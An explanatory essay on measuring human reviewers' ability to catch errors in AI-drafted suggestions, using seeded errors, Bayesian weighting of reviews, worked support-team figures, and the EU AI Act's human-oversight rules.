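A useful log records the context of each decision as well as the decision itself. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns that an override is not proof of tiredness or carelessness. It recommends tracking how many alerts people see, how long they take to respond, why they override them, and what happens to patients afterwards. For an AI tool, the developer should also store the exact suggestion and evidence on the screen, the model version, and the probability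 of showing that suggestion, which is needed to correct for exploration later. Time spent is only a rough guide. A reviewer who approves a long report in two seconds can't have read it, but a ten-minute review may include time away from the screen.

If the reviewer does nothing, the log should record the decision as missing. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 drafts, and people accept 500, reject 100 and ignore 400. The acceptance rate is 90% if silence counts as consent, 50% if it counts as rejection, and 83% if the developer leaves the ignored drafts out. The 83% figure may still be too high, because people may have ignored the drafts they liked least. The developer can check this by asking reviewers to decide on a random sample of the 400 ignored drafts.

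The training program should also give more weight to reviewers who are better at telling right from wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts a share *a* of correct suggestions and a share *b* of wrong ones. The *odds* that a suggestion is correct are the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability,

odds after an acceptance = odds before × a ÷ b

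odds after a rejection = odds before × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)

If a reviewer accepts correct suggestions at the same rate (*a*) as wrong ones (*b*), the decision does not change the odds that a suggestion is correct and is worthless for training. The further apart *a* and *b* are, the more the decision should count. The developer can measure *b* by planting errors among the suggestions, but also needs to measure *a*, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Measuring *a* requires some suggestions that an expert has already confirmed to be correct.

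A second person should review a random sample without seeing the first person's decision. This shows where reviewers disagree, and if their mistakes are independent, the developer can multiply the odds that a suggestion is correct by both reviewers' likelihood ratios. But two people who see the same screen and lack the same information will often make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should have more time and better access to the records.

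Finally, the developer needs a test set of answers written without AI suggestions. For a support tool, experienced staff could answer a few hundred real requests with the AI switched off. If they edited AI drafts instead, the model would score well partly because its own drafts had shaped the test answers. The developer must keep these answers out of training and replace them as products and policies change.

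### A support team with 200 seeded errors

Suppose a support team of ten people reviews AI-drafted replies to customers. Over a month, their company seeds 200 errors into the drafts, and the team catches 60. The estimated catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. This assumes that the seeded errors are as easy to spot as real ones, and that each review is a separate trial.

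Suppose also that 70% of the ordinary drafts are correct and that the team accepts 95% of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, the team accepts 665 of the 700 correct ones and 210 of the 300 wrong ones. So 76% of accepted drafts (665 of 875) are correct, compared with 70% of drafts that nobody has reviewed. The margin of error barely changes this figure, which would be 74% with a catch rate of 24% and 78% with a catch rate of 36%.

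As with the hurried reviewer, the rejections are more useful than the acceptances. Of the 125 drafts the team rejects, 90 (72%) are wrong. The company should keep the rejections, along with any replacement text that someone has checked, and stop using accepted drafts as correct examples.

Before changing the review process, the company should find out which errors the team missed. Suppose that, of the 200 seeded errors, the team caught 45 of the 80 in tone or wording but only 15 of the 120 in facts about orders and refunds. Telling people to concentrate harder would probably do little to help them catch factual errors if they can't see the order. The company should show the order record beside the draft, have software compare amounts and dates with the database, and send uncertain cases to someone who can look into them. If the software handles routine replies safely, people will also have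 fewer drafts to read.

The company can then seed another 200 errors. The table shows what different catch rates would mean if the team still accepts 95% of correct drafts.

| Seeded errors caught | Chance that an accepted draft is correct |
|---|---|
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 76% |
| 120 of 200 (60%) | 85% |
| 160 of 200 (80%) | 92% |

A careful second review can also improve the labels. Suppose the second reviewer accepts 95% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and makes mistakes independently of the first. A draft that both reviewers accept then has a 94% chance of being correct. If the second reviewer were no better than the first, the chance would be 81%.

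It is too early to weight the ten reviewers separately, because each has seen only about 20 seeded errors. Someone who caught six of them could have a true catch rate of anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The company could start everyone at the team's average and adjust each person's estimate as results arrive. For example, it could treat the team's 30% average as 20 earlier tests with six errors caught. A reviewer who then catches 12 out of 20 gets an estimate of 18 out of 40, or 45%, instead of 60%.

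The seeded errors need checking too. Tao and colleagues used a language model to write both the sound and the flawed suggestions, then inspected 152 of them. All the flawed ones in that sample had the intended flaw, but five of the supposedly sound ones had a problem. A company could avoid part of this difficulty by reusing real mistakes from past drafts, which would also make the test more realistic.

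### The objection that seeding deceives or burdens staff

Staff may reasonably object to an employer that secretly puts mistakes in their work and counts how many they miss. The company can remove most of the deception by telling them that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which. The warning may make them more careful and so raise the measured catch rate. But if the company keeps planting errors, staff will do all their reviews under the same warning, so the measured rate will apply to the training data collected from those reviews.

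If each test draft takes a minute to review, 200 of them will take the team three hours and 20 minutes in total, or 20 minutes per person. The company also has to write the errors, stop any accepted ones from reaching customers, and remove them from the training log. It should put the errors in copies of closed cases so that no real customer waits for a reply. In a hospital, using a simulated inbox is safer than putting false advice in a real patient's messages.

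A greater danger is that managers will use the results to discipline reviewers. Those who fear missing a seeded error may reject every doubtful draft, which lowers *a* as well as *b* and doesn't help customers. It is better to use the results to improve the screen and set training weights, and to show reviewers privately what they missed.

If staff still refuse seeded errors, double review can give a rough catch rate instead. If the second reviewer finds 120 real errors in 1,000 drafts, and the first reviewer had caught 36 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 30%. The true rate is probably lower, because the errors the second reviewer finds are likely to be the easier ones. Measuring how often both reviewers miss the same error requires seeded errors or a full investigation of the drafts.

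### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as tools that select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

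Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, includes a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. A medical tool that retrained itself on notes it had helped to write would clearly pose this risk.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. An override button and a warning about automation bias would address part of Article 14, but they would not show that reviewers can find the system's mistakes. A seeded-error test would be more direct evidence of effective oversight. Many tools, including most assistants that draft sales emails, would fall outside the high-risk category, so such tests would be voluntary for their makers.

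These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.
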